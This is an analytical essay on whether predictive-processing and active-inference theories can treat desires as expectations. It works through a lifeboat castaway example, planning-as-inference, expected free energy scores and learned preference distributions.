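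Adding an exception, such as "unless the water is contaminated", would not be enough, because the person would also need exceptions for water that belongs to someone else, water that a child needs more, and so on. Each yes-or-no fact that matters doubles the number of possible situations, so twenty such facts give more than a million. Klein thinks it implausible that we have beliefs this complex, or that we are born with expectations fitted to nearly every situation. In the belief–desire picture, the person keeps their other beliefs and simply comes to prefer bottled drinks to tap water.

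In the 2018 paper, Klein answers the appeal to economy with a comparison to computers. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, can have very few states and symbols, but its inputs must then be complicated. A mind built only from predictions might similarly need an enormous number of them.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that goals differ in how strongly they resist evidence, and that the brain's model includes expectations about when to revise a prediction and when to act on it. This allows a person to drop the prediction about drinking. But the expectation that controls the switch has to respond to the harm the water would do, not only to how often the person drinks, so it partly functions as a preference.

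A better reply is that the fixed expectation could be "I am healthy and well hydrated" instead of "I drink water". News of the contamination would then change an ordinary belief about what the water does, and the goal could stay fixed. A belief–desire theorist would probably describe the case similarly, since the person wanted the water only as a means. This weakens the example as a case of learning new values. A clearer case would be a person who loses their taste for alcohol without learning anything new about its effects.

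But to choose a drink, the person in this reply needs both the fixed expectation of health and an accurate probability of health for each drink, just as the castaway in the lifeboat needs both the fixed expectation of a meal and a forecast for each act.

Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, adds the practical worry that a brain learning about the world only from its prediction errors can be slow to correct its model. If each error signal shows only whether a guess was right or wrong, the brain can at best halve the remaining possibilities with each guess, so it needs about ten guesses to find the right one among a thousand. More detailed errors reduce the number of guesses, but sending them takes nearly as many resources as sending the original information. Slow correction could matter to a castaway, who may have only minutes before a ship passes. Klein accepts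 that predictive models succeed at some narrower tasks, such as controlling movement, so the letter counts mainly against extending them to all motivation.

He also does not think that the dark room problem refutes the free energy principle itself. He allows that the principle might still hold as an idealised description, and that real animals might embody their motives in many ways consistent with it.

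### "Belief" as a technical word

Proponents can also reply that the critics have misunderstood the word "belief". In active inference, as in Bayesian statistics, a belief is any probability distribution over a set of states. Junker and colleagues point out that such a distribution need not work like an everyday belief, because its role depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The system may revise the distribution to fit the world or act to make the world fit the distribution. Saying that the castaway "believes" they will eat may mean only that some distribution in their brain gives eating a high probability.

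Bets can help show which distribution is a belief in the everyday sense. If a ticket pays one dollar when the castaway eats, someone who believes the probability of eating is 0.99 would think 99 cents a fair price for it, and someone who believes it is 0.10 would think 10 cents fair. A castaway who held both beliefs might buy the ticket for 99 cents and sell it for 10, losing 89 cents whether or not they ate. A reasonable castaway would use 0.10 for both transactions, so 0.99 isn't their opinion about whether they will eat, even if it affects what they do.

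This reply removes the contradiction, but only by giving up the claim that wanting is expecting, as most readers would understand it. It keeps only the claim that a probability distribution can encode what an agent wants. Wants and expectations can both be written as probability distributions and still differ, just as a company's planned and actual spending are both listed as sums of money. Yon and colleagues said in 2020 that they would welcome an explicit distinction between beliefs and desires within predictive theories, but added that error minimisation could then only partly unify the sciences of mind and life.

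It may still be useful to put wants in the same format as beliefs. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) takes this idea from predictive processing and proposes that agents have "goal-models", which are like models of the world but represent how the agent wants the world to be. One can then talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which a utility function doesn't supply. Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already close to its goal and only has to correct its course, like a rocket locked on to a target. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far away for that, and first has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. The castaway is also too far from the goal and has to choose a plan in the same way.

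### Can the two probabilities belong to different states?

The premise that one state can't give the same outcome two probabilities is indisputable, because a single distribution gives each outcome only one. It is less clear whether the castaway's two probabilities have to belong to one state.

Schwarz gives a reason to think that an agent must represent its actual situation separately from its goal. To reach for a slice of pizza, a person has to know that they aren't eating it yet, where their arms and the pizza are, and what lies in between. If their brain represented the pizza as already in their mouth, it could hardly guide their hand to the plate. Klein credits Schwarz with this point and agrees that it would be absurd to say we act because we hallucinate the goal.

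A defender could answer that the two representations are about different times. "I am not eating now" is consistent with "I will be eating in a minute", and the second is usually true when there is pizza on the table. This answer fails in the lifeboat case, because both probabilities are about the same meal at the same time.

A longer time scale does not help either. Someone who has eaten on almost every day of their life can reasonably expect to eat on most days and still expect to go hungry today. Being in a lifeboat is relevant evidence, and once the castaway takes it into account, the general expectation provides no further information about today. If that expectation still makes them act as though they will eat today, it is no longer just a summary of their past.

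Yon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to movement. One state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. Active inference handles this by discounting the senses until the movement is complete. But people can adjust a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it, so they must be tracking the hand as it moves.

The brain might discount only the signals from muscles and joints and leave vision at full weight. It would then have two states, an accurate visual estimate of where the hand is and a false bodily prediction. Discounting is also easier to accept for a movement that takes a second than for a plan that may take days. A castaway who discounted all evidence about ships until they were rescued would probably miss a passing ship.

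The two probabilities could also belong to different levels of the brain. Clark (2015), in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, considers a person in a famine who consciously expects no food, and suggests that parts of the brain with special links to action may predict food anyway. In the lifeboat, the conscious forecast would be 0.10 and the deeper prediction 0.99, and no single state would have to contain both.

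But Clark doubts whether the deeper state is a prediction. It may be merely implicit in the way many simple bodily mechanisms interact, which would make it more like the healing of skin. His book *Surfing Uncertainty* treats such features as part of the background to prediction, along with the shape of an animal's body. By 2020, however, writing with Van de Cruys and Friston, he counted the expectation of adequate glucose during a famine as one of the brain's optimistic predictions. If hunger is only part of the background, wanting food isn't expecting it. If hunger is a prediction, the castaway has one state that follows the evidence about food and another that drives them to get it, which is very close to having a belief and a desire. Yon and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as others do.

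Kiverstein and colleagues defend a later version, in which desires come from predictions they call "first priors". Feelings help to set the precision of other predictions, so that people experience their surroundings as full of things that invite action. A flare would stand out to a hungry castaway, but it should do so only while it offers a chance of rescue, and it should lose its appeal if it is likely to set fire to the boat. The castaway's feelings must therefore depend on what he expects to happen as well as on what he wants.

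The levels therefore have to work together. A deep expectation of food contains no information about ships or flares, so it can't favour signalling over drifting on its own. The conscious forecast has that information but no preference for eating. Yet if the levels are connected as predictive coding describes, a disagreement between them is an error that the brain tries to remove. Lowering the deeper expectation would take away the castaway's motive. Raising the forecast would preserve the motive but lead the castaway to believe in a ship for which they have no evidence.

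## Wishful thinking: what a goal held as a belief does to a plan

Suppose the castaway's brain raises the forecast to match the goal. The castaway signals, holds "I will eat" at 0.99, and adjusts every other belief until they all fit together again. Only a nearby ship can bring a meal, so if the castaway eats, there is certainly a ship. If the castaway signals and goes hungry, there is still a small chance that a ship was near and its crew missed the flare. That chance is 0.025 / 0.90, or about 0.028. The new probability of a ship averages the two cases, using the new probabilities of eating and not eating as weights:

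$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.028 \approx 0.99$$

A moment ago it was 0.125, and nothing has appeared on the horizon.

This belief leads to bad choices in the rest of the plan. Suppose thirst from rationing water reduces utility by 1, and running out reduces it by 10 if nobody comes. On the honest forecast, rescue fails with probability 0.90, so rationing prevents an average loss of 9, far more than the 1 lost to thirst. On the inflated forecast, rescue fails with probability 0.01, so rationing prevents an average loss of only 0.1, and the castaway would choose to drink the water now.

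The belief also removes the reason to fire the flare. If a castaway who drifts makes the same adjustment, the probability of a ship is again 0.99, and the probability that a lookout on it spots the boat rises from 0.16 to 0.999. Signalling and drifting now both lead to a meal with probability 0.99.

Looking around does not help either. Suppose the castaway would spot a nearby ship nine times out of ten, but scans the horizon and sees none. Without the wishful belief, the probability of a ship falls to about 0.014. A castaway who keeps the probability of the meal at 0.99 still assigns a probability of 0.99 to a ship, and concludes that they must have overlooked it.

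### Byrnes's two answers

Treating a goal as a belief leads to what Byrnes calls the "wishful thinking problem". If hungry people have a strong prior that they are going to eat, that prior favours the sensible prediction that they will go to a restaurant, but it equally favours the prediction that food will appear in their mouths. Byrnes at first thought the solution was obvious: our prior against magic is stronger than our prior that we will eat.

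That deals with food appearing by magic, but not with overconfidence that a ship will come. The calculation above already includes the prior against food from nowhere. If such food has a probability of one in a billion, then given that the castaway eats, the probability that the food came from nowhere is about one in a hundred million. Otherwise it came from the ship. With a strong goal-belief, the castaway settles on the most probable story that ends in a meal, which in the lifeboat is false seven times out of eight. Byrnes's solution could also make the castaway's knowledge of shipping stronger than the prior about eating, but then the probability of a meal drops back to 0.10 and the prior about eating no longer has any effect.

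Byrnes later took nearly the opposite view, that an agent avoids wishful thinking by keeping its plans and desires separate from its beliefs and updating the two differently. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* argues that learning to act takes a different algorithm from learning to predict. When a prediction fails, the senses show what the right prediction would have been, but when an action fails, nothing shows which action would have worked, so the brain has to learn by trial and error. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes points out that people don't spend the day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them stuffed with cash, because their model of the world is trained on what they see rather than what they would like to see.

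*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) grants that some of Byrnes's arguments are valid but argues that none is strong enough to justify giving up the principle. The argument about trial and error does have a gap, because it concerns how an agent learns to act, and the castaway has one flare and no past rescues to learn from. They have to decide from what they already believe, and an algorithm built for inference can do that very well.

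### Supposing success without believing in it

Planning as inference means choosing the actions that would be probable if the goal were reached. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit describes action in active inference as asking where your muscles are likely to be, given that you will be holding a cup of tea. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the formal framework to a 2003 paper by Attias, and engineers have since used it to control robots and other machines.

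The castaway starts by giving signalling and drifting equal probabilities, then supposes that the meal has happened and asks which act probably came before it:

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{meal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The method ranks signalling first. With the faulty flare, which brings a meal with probability 0.0125, the answer drops to 5/13 and the method ranks drifting first. So it ranks the acts correctly in both cases.

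Supposing a meal also raises the probability of a ship to 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that conditioning on success changes the planner's beliefs about the starting situation as well as its choice of acts. A careful planner therefore uses the 5/6 to choose between the acts and discards the new probability of a ship. When the castaway turns to the water supply, they still put that probability at 0.125, because they only supposed the meal and did not come to believe in it.

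This result depends on the equal starting probabilities. If the castaway began with only 0.1 for signalling, perhaps because they have hardly ever fired a flare, the answer would be 0.36 and they would drift. Levine notes that one can always treat unequal starting probabilities as part of the reward, so a habit of drifting has the same effect as a liking for it. Basing the starting probabilities on the agent's usual behaviour therefore builds in a preference for that behaviour.

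### The swim to the island

A meal either happens or it doesn't. When outcomes can be better or worse by degrees, the planner needs some way to turn utilities into a probability of "success". Levine's tutorial uses the exponential: the probability that an outcome counts as a success is proportional to exp(u), where u is its utility. (Subtracting the same constant from every utility keeps these probabilities below 1 and doesn't affect the comparison.)

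Suppose the castaway can stay in the boat, for a guaranteed utility of 2, or swim towards what may be an island. Swimming has an equal chance of giving a utility of 4 or −1.

| Choice | Expected utility | Average of exp(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the boat: 2 for certain | 2 | 7.4 |
| Swim: 4 or −1 | 1.5 | 27.5 |
| Swim among sharks: 4 or −100 | −48 | 27.3 |

Staying has the higher expected utility, but swimming has almost four times the weight. With equal starting probabilities, the planner gives swimming a probability of 0.79. Adding sharks hardly changes swimming's weight, because exp(−1) is already close to zero and exp(−100) can't be much lower. Levine warns that such a planner may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

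Levine explains the error as a mistake about control. The planner behaves as though it could influence luck, at a price. The following identity shows what the price is:

$$\ln \sum_o P(o)\,e^{U(o)} = \max_{Q}\Big\{\sum_o Q(o)\,U(o) - \mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,P\big]\Big\}$$

Here $P$ gives the real probabilities of the swim's outcomes, and $Q$ gives imagined ones. The planner can choose any $Q$, but its score is reduced by the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$. For the swim, the best choice is to imagine reaching the island with probability 0.993. That raises the average utility from 1.5 to 3.97 with a penalty of only 0.65 nats, so the swim scores about 3.31, against 2 for the boat. The penalty for treating an even chance as a certainty is never more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however terrible the other outcome is. The castaway who inflated the probability of a ship made the same kind of mistake.

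The standard remedy prevents this pretence by letting the inference change only the policy. Levine holds fixed the starting situation and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which acts lead to outcomes. $Q$ must then equal $P$, so the penalty is zero and only the expected utility remains. The boat scores 2 and the swim 1.5. Levine calls the fix "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain conditioning, but shows that it is a recognised form of approximate inference.

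Even then the planner sometimes picks the worse option, because it maximises expected utility plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It stays with probability 0.62 and swims with probability 0.38. If every utility is ten times larger, it stays with probability 0.993. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale of utilities arbitrary, but in this method the scale affects how often the castaway chooses the worse option. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) interprets the scale as a measure of uncertainty about the agent's preferences, with small rewards representing an agent that isn't sure what it wants. Always taking the most probable act instead gives the same choice as expected utility theory.

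### Why use the exponential at all?

An easy way to avoid the island error in a one-off choice is to rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and use them directly as probabilities of success. Staying then correctly ranks above swimming, with a success probability of 0.6 against 0.5. The lifeboat calculation worked because its utilities were already on this scale, with 1 for a meal and 0 for hunger.

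Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, explain what the exponential is for. Rewards collected at successive steps add up, while the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, and standard inference algorithms can then handle it one piece at a time. The price is the taste for risk, which they control with a parameter λ:

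$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln \sum_o P(o)\,e^{\lambda U(o)}$$

At λ = 1 the swim scores 3.31, as before. At λ = 0.1 it scores 1.81, below the boat's 2. As λ approaches zero, the swim's score approaches its expected utility of 1.5.

They argue more broadly that researchers in this field have used "inference" to mean several different things. Each kind of inference gives a different weight to the terms that measure uncertainty, and planning needs its own weights. They conclude that the usual kinds are adequate only where outcomes depend little on chance, which rules out a lifeboat with a one in eight chance of a ship coming.

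Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, apply this correction to active inference. Without it, they say, a planner can count on lucky events that its own policy can't bring about. In three simulated grid worlds, agents using the full method did better than agents without the correction. But the correction alone does not stop the castaway from swimming. In a single choice between two acts, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' corrected formula still favours the swim by 3.31 to 2 at λ = 1, so the planner must also use a small λ or hold the dynamics fixed. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* avoids the problem by treating the whole policy as the unknown and scoring it by its ordinary expected return, so the averaging over good and bad luck comes first.

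Byrnes is therefore right that plans and predictions must not contaminate each other, but a single algorithm can produce both, as long as the agent doesn't adopt what it inferred from an imagined success as a belief about the sea. This is a considerable concession for the original theory, because the belief "I will eat", held at 0.99, no longer has any function. The castaway has a forecast that his goals don't distort and a set of utilities, and he uses inference to search for the policy that best serves those utilities.

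### Do people believe what they want?

Kulveit treats the objection as a prediction that people should do "some amount of wishful thinking by default" if the brain's design makes it hard to separate wishes from expectations. For example, someone who badly hopes to meet a friend may mistake a stranger for that friend. Kulveit thinks this feature could explain quite a lot of the biases that psychologists list separately.

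The argument is fair, since a theory of human minds ought to predict human mistakes. But Byrnes also expects wishful thinking, for a different reason. In *Valence & Beliefs*, desires can't set beliefs directly, but they influence where people look, what they read and how long they think about something. A castaway might stare for an hour at a patch of haze that could be smoke and put off measuring the water. Byrnes adds that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, whereas mistakes about politics have little effect on them. So finding some wishful thinking doesn't favour Kulveit over Byrnes, and the size of the effect matters more.

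People tend to predict what they prefer. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite a study of the 1932 US presidential election in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. In another study, 93% of more than a thousand soccer fans predicted that their own team would win. Across US presidential races between 1950 and 1982, the correlation between how people meant to vote and whom they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

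None of this shows that the wish caused the expectation. Voters may come to support a candidate because they expect them to win, or the same news may affect both their preference and their forecast. Optimism also has causes unrelated to wishes, as when a roulette player expects their number to come up because they mistakenly think it is "due".

Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only studies that varied how desirable an outcome was and then asked people to predict it, judge its likelihood or bet on it. In a simple case, people judge whether a desired card will be drawn from a deck. The review also excluded outcomes that people could control. A runner who wants to win will train harder and can reasonably expect to do better, so their optimism need not be a bias. This restriction suits the lifeboat, because the castaway has some control over whether they eat but none over whether a ship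 is near.

They found the evidence "surprisingly thin" and the results mixed, although they find the evidence for motivated reasoning in general compelling. They suggest that forecasts are different because events will soon show whether they were right, and people don't like being wrong or disappointed. They also discuss how a desire might make people less optimistic. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting something means expecting it, since a stronger desire should then always raise the expectation.

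In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl report that desire affects people's answers differently depending on whether they are asked how likely an outcome is or whether it will happen. Someone can guess that the winning card will be drawn and still think its chances are even. Holding a goal as a belief requires the probability itself to rise, not only the guess to change.

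The best evidence for Kulveit's view comes from a study of sports fans. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed fans' predictions through a season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. The fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. By comparing predictions across different preferences and match-ups, the researchers traced the optimism to desire. An expectation that survives months of contrary results looks something like a fixed prior. However, Massey and colleagues also suggest that experience gives fans more material to justify the prediction they prefer, which is close to Byrnes's explanation.

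Even the fans' bias is far smaller than a goal held as a belief would require. To give a meal a probability of 0.99, the castaway has to raise its odds from 1:9 to 99:1, an increase of almost nine hundred times, and the odds on a ship have to rise about seven hundred times. If desire shifted beliefs this much, anyone who stood to win money on a card would be almost certain of drawing it, and researchers would hardly have argued for decades over whether desire affects forecasts at all. Even in 1932, about a quarter of Hoover's supporters did not predict that he would win. The experiments can't rule out that hunger biases people more than a small prize does, but it would have to bias them far more to close the gap.

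A small effect of wishes on forecasts fits the evidence much better. Suppose hunger raises the castaway's probability of a meal from 0.10 to 0.15. The probability of a ship then rises from 0.125 to about 0.17, and rationing the water is still clearly worthwhile. People could plausibly make an error of this size. But a castaway who gives a meal a probability of 0.15 still expects to go hungry, so the error can't explain why they reach for the flare.

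## Preferences as a separate distribution over outcomes

To plan sensibly, the castaway needs a realistic estimate of the probability of a meal, 0.10, and a separate reason to work for it. The main repair in active inference is to give the agent separate distributions for predictions and preferences. The prediction distribution, Q, contains the probabilities of future outcomes under a given policy. The preference distribution, C, gives high values to the outcomes the agent wants. The agent favours the policy whose predicted outcomes come closest to the preferred ones.

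*The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) gives an early version of this approach, in which a simulated player starts a 16-round game with a low offer that may disappear or turn into a high offer. The chance of ever receiving the high offer is at most a half, but the player's goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.78 to ending the game with it. The player compares policies by using the real odds to predict the outcomes of each, then measuring how far that prediction is from the goal distribution. The 0.78 is therefore a target, and the player can aim for the high offer without the odds being in its favour.

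This first version scored policies only by the states they were likely to end in. According to Junker and colleagues, Friston and several co-authors introduced the fuller score, expected free energy, in 2015. It also includes what the agent would learn by following a policy.

### The parts of the model

The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process. Time passes in steps, each hidden state depends only on the previous state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only observations, which depend on the current state. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* lists five parts of the model, each labelled with a letter.

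| Part | What it contains | In the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | With a ship near, a meal has probability 0.8 if the flare has gone up and 0.16 if it hasn't; with no ship, 0 |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the act | Firing turns an unused flare into a used one; neither act brings a ship |
| C | The preferred outcomes | Eating 0.99, staying hungry 0.01 |
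| D | Beliefs about the starting state | A ship is near with probability 0.125 |
| E | How likely each policy is apart from its score, as with a habit | Both equally likely |

The forecast depends on A, B and D but not on C. It gives a meal a probability of 0.10 after signalling and 0.02 after drifting. *Chaotic Itinerancy in Collective Behaviour Emerging from Active Inference* accordingly describes an agent as a predictive model paired with a preference model.

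Some versions define C over hidden states instead of observations. This lets C favour the dying castaway's letter in a bottle being read, which a preference about observations can't do because the castaway will observe the same thing either way.

### Expected free energy

The expected free energy of a policy π is

$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big] + \sum_s Q(s \mid \pi)\,H\big[P(o \mid s)\big]$$

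and a lower score is better. The first term is called risk, though it has little to do with what economists mean by the word. It measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe it as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent.

The second term is ambiguity. The entropy $H[P(o \mid s)]$ measures the uncertainty about observations in a given hidden state, so ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state. Looking for a ship in fog has high ambiguity, because the castaway might see only grey whether or not a ship is there.

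Risk contains a hidden bonus for uncertain outcomes. The KL divergence equals the average surprise of the predicted outcomes under C, minus the entropy of those outcomes, so a policy with more varied outcomes gets a lower score. The 2013 version leaves it at that, and Friston and colleagues call the entropy an exploration bonus. Adding ambiguity takes back the part of the bonus that comes from mere noise. What remains is the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hidden state:

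$$G(\pi) = -\sum_o Q(o \mid \pi)\,\ln C(o) \;-\; \text{information gain}$$

In this form, a policy does well if it tends to lead to outcomes with a high log-preference and if it tells the agent something about the world. Both forms give the same number. (Whether an agent that minimises free energy must use this score is disputed.)

### Scoring the lifeboat

Suppose C gives eating a probability of 0.99 and hunger 0.01. The risk of signalling is

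$$0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.99} + 0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} = -0.23 + 4.05 = 3.82$$

Only the states with a ship contribute to ambiguity, because without one the castaway is certain to stay hungry. If a ship is near and the flare has gone up, the probability of a meal is 0.8, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Multiplying this by the 0.125 probability of a ship gives an ambiguity of 0.06 nats. The same steps give the scores for drifting.

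| Act | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Average surprise under C | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 3.82 | 0.06 | 3.88 | 4.15 | 0.26 |
| Drift | 4.42 | 0.05 | 4.47 | 4.51 | 0.04 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it also gives G, apart from rounding. The agent favours signalling even though it predicts hunger with a probability of 0.90. It does not need to believe that a ship is coming, so it can still ration the water according to what it actually predicts.

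The average surprises of 4.15 and 4.51 are the same as under the fixed prior of 0.99, but the forecast, which that calculation had to take from elsewhere, now comes from Q.

The information gain comes from what the castaway would learn about the ship. If they fire the flare and stay hungry, the probability that a ship was near falls from 0.125 to 0.028. If they drift and stay hungry, it falls only to 0.107, because a lookout would probably have missed the boat anyway. Signalling is better by 0.59 nats, with 0.37 from the preference for eating and 0.22 from information. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, expected free energy without preferences reduces to information gain. A castaway who didn't care about food would therefore still fire the flare to find out about the ship, which is one way the theory can depart from expected utility.

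The split between risk and ambiguity depends partly on how the theorist describes the world. If "rescued" were a hidden state, and being rescued always meant a meal, knowing the state would leave no uncertainty about the meal. Ambiguity would then be zero for both acts, and G would be 3.82 and 4.42. The ranking stays the same here, but two theorists who agree on every probability of a meal can still get different scores.

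The agent that minimised the entropy of its own forecast chose wrongly in all three versions of the lifeboat example. Ranking the acts by expected free energy gives the correct order in each.

| Situation | Chance of a meal: signal / drift | G: signal / drift | Favoured act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.10 / 0.02 | 3.88 / 4.47 | Signal |
| Ship in plain view | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.93 / 3.87 | Signal |
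| Faulty flare | 0.0125 / 0.02 | 4.52 / 4.47 | Drift |

### From a score to an act

A lower score makes an act more probable, but the standard rule does not simply pick the lowest. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The precision γ determines how strongly differences in score affect the choice. If γ is 1, the castaway signals with probability 0.64 and drifts with probability 0.36, even though they have a flare and lose nothing by firing it. Raising γ to 5 increases the probability of signalling to 0.95, and raising it to 8 increases it to 0.99.

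Strengthening the preference has a limited effect on the choice. Raising C(eat) from 0.99 to 0.999999 increases the probability of signalling only to 0.79. The two acts differ by just 0.08 in their chance of a meal, so most of the added surprise of going hungry counts equally against both.

In *The anatomy of choice*, the agent infers the precision instead of being given it. Precision is higher when the goal looks more attainable. In the simulated game, it rose to its maximum of 8 once the high offer arrived, and it fell when the low offer disappeared. Friston and colleagues compare these changes to the firing of dopamine cells. For the scores above, their rule gives a precision of about 1.6 in the original lifeboat and 4.1 with a ship in plain view. The castaway then signals 72% of the time in the original lifeboat and practically always when the ship is in view.

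That may be a fair description of how people become discouraged, but it is poor advice. A small chance of rescue is no reason to be less sure which act makes rescue more likely, since signalling is better than drifting whether or not a ship is likely to come.

The easy solution is to take the most probable act. Torresan and colleagues' agents do something close to this by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each next act and taking the act with the highest total. With only two policies, the castaway would always signal. Some randomness can still be useful when two acts score the same, as for the donkey between two equal bales of hay. Junker and colleagues argue that an agent with only predictions cannot choose between the bales if its predictions are equally precise. Drawing the act at random from the softmax probabilities would break the tie.

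### Is C a belief or a desire?

Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two theories under one name. In what they call the optimistic version, the agent predicts favourable outcomes and acts to make the predictions come true. In the preference version, the agent compares the predicted results of its policies with preferred outcomes. They think critics and proponents have overlooked the difference because both assume that a predictive theory cannot include desires.

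In their example, an agent lives in a world where everything is either blue or red. Its preference distribution, C, favours seeing red. The agent explores, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue everywhere. C does not change, so the agent still prefers red. The optimistic version would need the agent to keep predicting red.

They call C a desire because the agent uses it to choose and because it can stay the same while beliefs about the world change. The same is true in the lifeboat, where smoke on the horizon changes D but not C, and the tin of biscuits changes C but not D. The model therefore has two states that can change independently, as the stricter test of representing a rescue plan requires.

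Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer came to a similar view in 2022. According to Junker and colleagues, the three identify terms in expected free energy that function like desires in everyday psychology, because the agent changes the world to fit them. Junker and colleagues put more weight on how an agent acquires its preferences.

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston disagree with both in their 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote. They write that an agent using expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. A preference for a course of action then becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do, and to encounter".

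This is half right. The softmax probabilities can be read as the agent's expectations about its own acts. The castaway expects to signal with probability 0.64, which is accurate if they choose by drawing from those probabilities. But they do not expect to get a meal, because their forecast probability of one, averaged over both acts with the same probabilities, is only 0.07. A belief that they will realise their preferences would be false, and the calculation of G does not use it.

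A better defence starts from the remark in *The anatomy of choice* that the divergence is between the final outcomes the agent expects when it considers its current state and those it expects when it doesn't. On this reading, C is what a creature like the castaway expects before taking the lifeboat into account. But evidence would override an ordinary prior, whereas C keeps its full influence on the choice after the castaway has considered everything they know about ships and flares. C also need not match what usually happens, since the agent that prefers red may never have seen anything red. Because this expectation need not fit either the past or the future, it functions as a desire.

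Friston has since co-authored a paper that takes the opposite view. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose that agency requires acts grounded in beliefs and desires. They say that active inference "explicitly preserves this classical structure", because the agent's probabilities for hidden states represent its beliefs and its prior preferences represent its desires. They cite Junker and colleagues in the discussion.

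One example is a maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It starts with even odds on where the cheese is and plans only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue first because doing so gains it one bit (0.69 nats) of information. The cue makes the agent certain where the cheese is but doesn't change its preference for cheese over shock.

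### How goals can leak back into beliefs

C can still affect the forecast even when it is stored separately. In the 2013 version, the agent's belief about the present state depends on the current observation, the previous state and how good the present state would be for reaching the goal. The precision multiplies the last of these. Friston and colleagues call the effect an optimism bias. It does no harm in their game because the player sees directly which offer is available, and the bias can't override that observation.

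The castaway can't see whether a ship is near. If one is, signalling would bring the outcome close to C, but otherwise nothing would, so the bias favours a ship. If the precision stays at 1, the castaway's probability for a ship rises from 0.125 to 0.88. If the castaway also infers the precision, a more probable ship makes the goal look more attainable, which raises the precision and strengthens the bias, making a ship seem more probable still. The equations settle only when the castaway is practically certain of a ship, without any evidence. Like the wishful castaway described earlier, they then drink water that they ought to ration.

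Friston and colleagues count the bias in the theory's favour because people are often optimistic, and they suggest that too much precision might resemble the false perceptions of schizophrenia. But the effect in the lifeboat is far larger than ordinary optimism. In the later equations that Sajid and colleagues set out, the agent infers the hidden states under each policy from its observations and the states before and after, without using its preferences. The probability of a ship then stays at 0.125. The repair therefore needs both a separate place for C and a rule for updating beliefs that ignores it.

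### How beliefs can leak back into goals

Torresan and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the contents of C in advance, and that hardly anyone has studied how to choose them. They tested four kinds of C on a small grid where agents started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Some agents had a hard preference, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a soft preference that spread the probability out. Half of each kind also had a preferred square for every step along the way. The agents with hard preferences for each step did best, and all ten of them reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on. Agents that preferred only the final corner made more mistakes but found all six shortest routes.

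The designers of these agents chose the goal, much as an economist would assign utilities. Sajid and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the agent learn C from experience. Their agent moves around a frozen lake that contains a frisbee and a hole. It starts with no preferences, counts how often it meets each outcome, and comes to prefer the more frequent ones. Some agents happened to find the frisbee repeatedly and came to seek it. Others kept falling into the hole and came to prefer that. In a version where the agent was also learning about the lake, it went straight to the hole after five trials.

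Sajid and colleagues accept this result. On their view, an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of life, whatever an observer thinks of it. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) turns this idea into a learning mechanism called Pepper, through which an agent accumulates preferences from experience without any reward in training or testing.

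In the lifeboat, the method can defeat the purpose of having a separate C. Suppose an agent starts at sea with a count of one for eating and one for hunger, then misses thirty meals. Its C now gives eating a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03. Signalling scores 0.11 and drifting 0.06, so the agent drifts. The missed meals have lowered the agent's preference for eating, and its forecast of a meal was low all along.

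Under this rule, a person who had eaten thousands of meals before the shipwreck would take a long time to start preferring hunger, because thirty missed meals would hardly change the proportions. But someone who had been hungry for most of their life would prefer to stay hungry, which seems wrong because hunger makes people want food.

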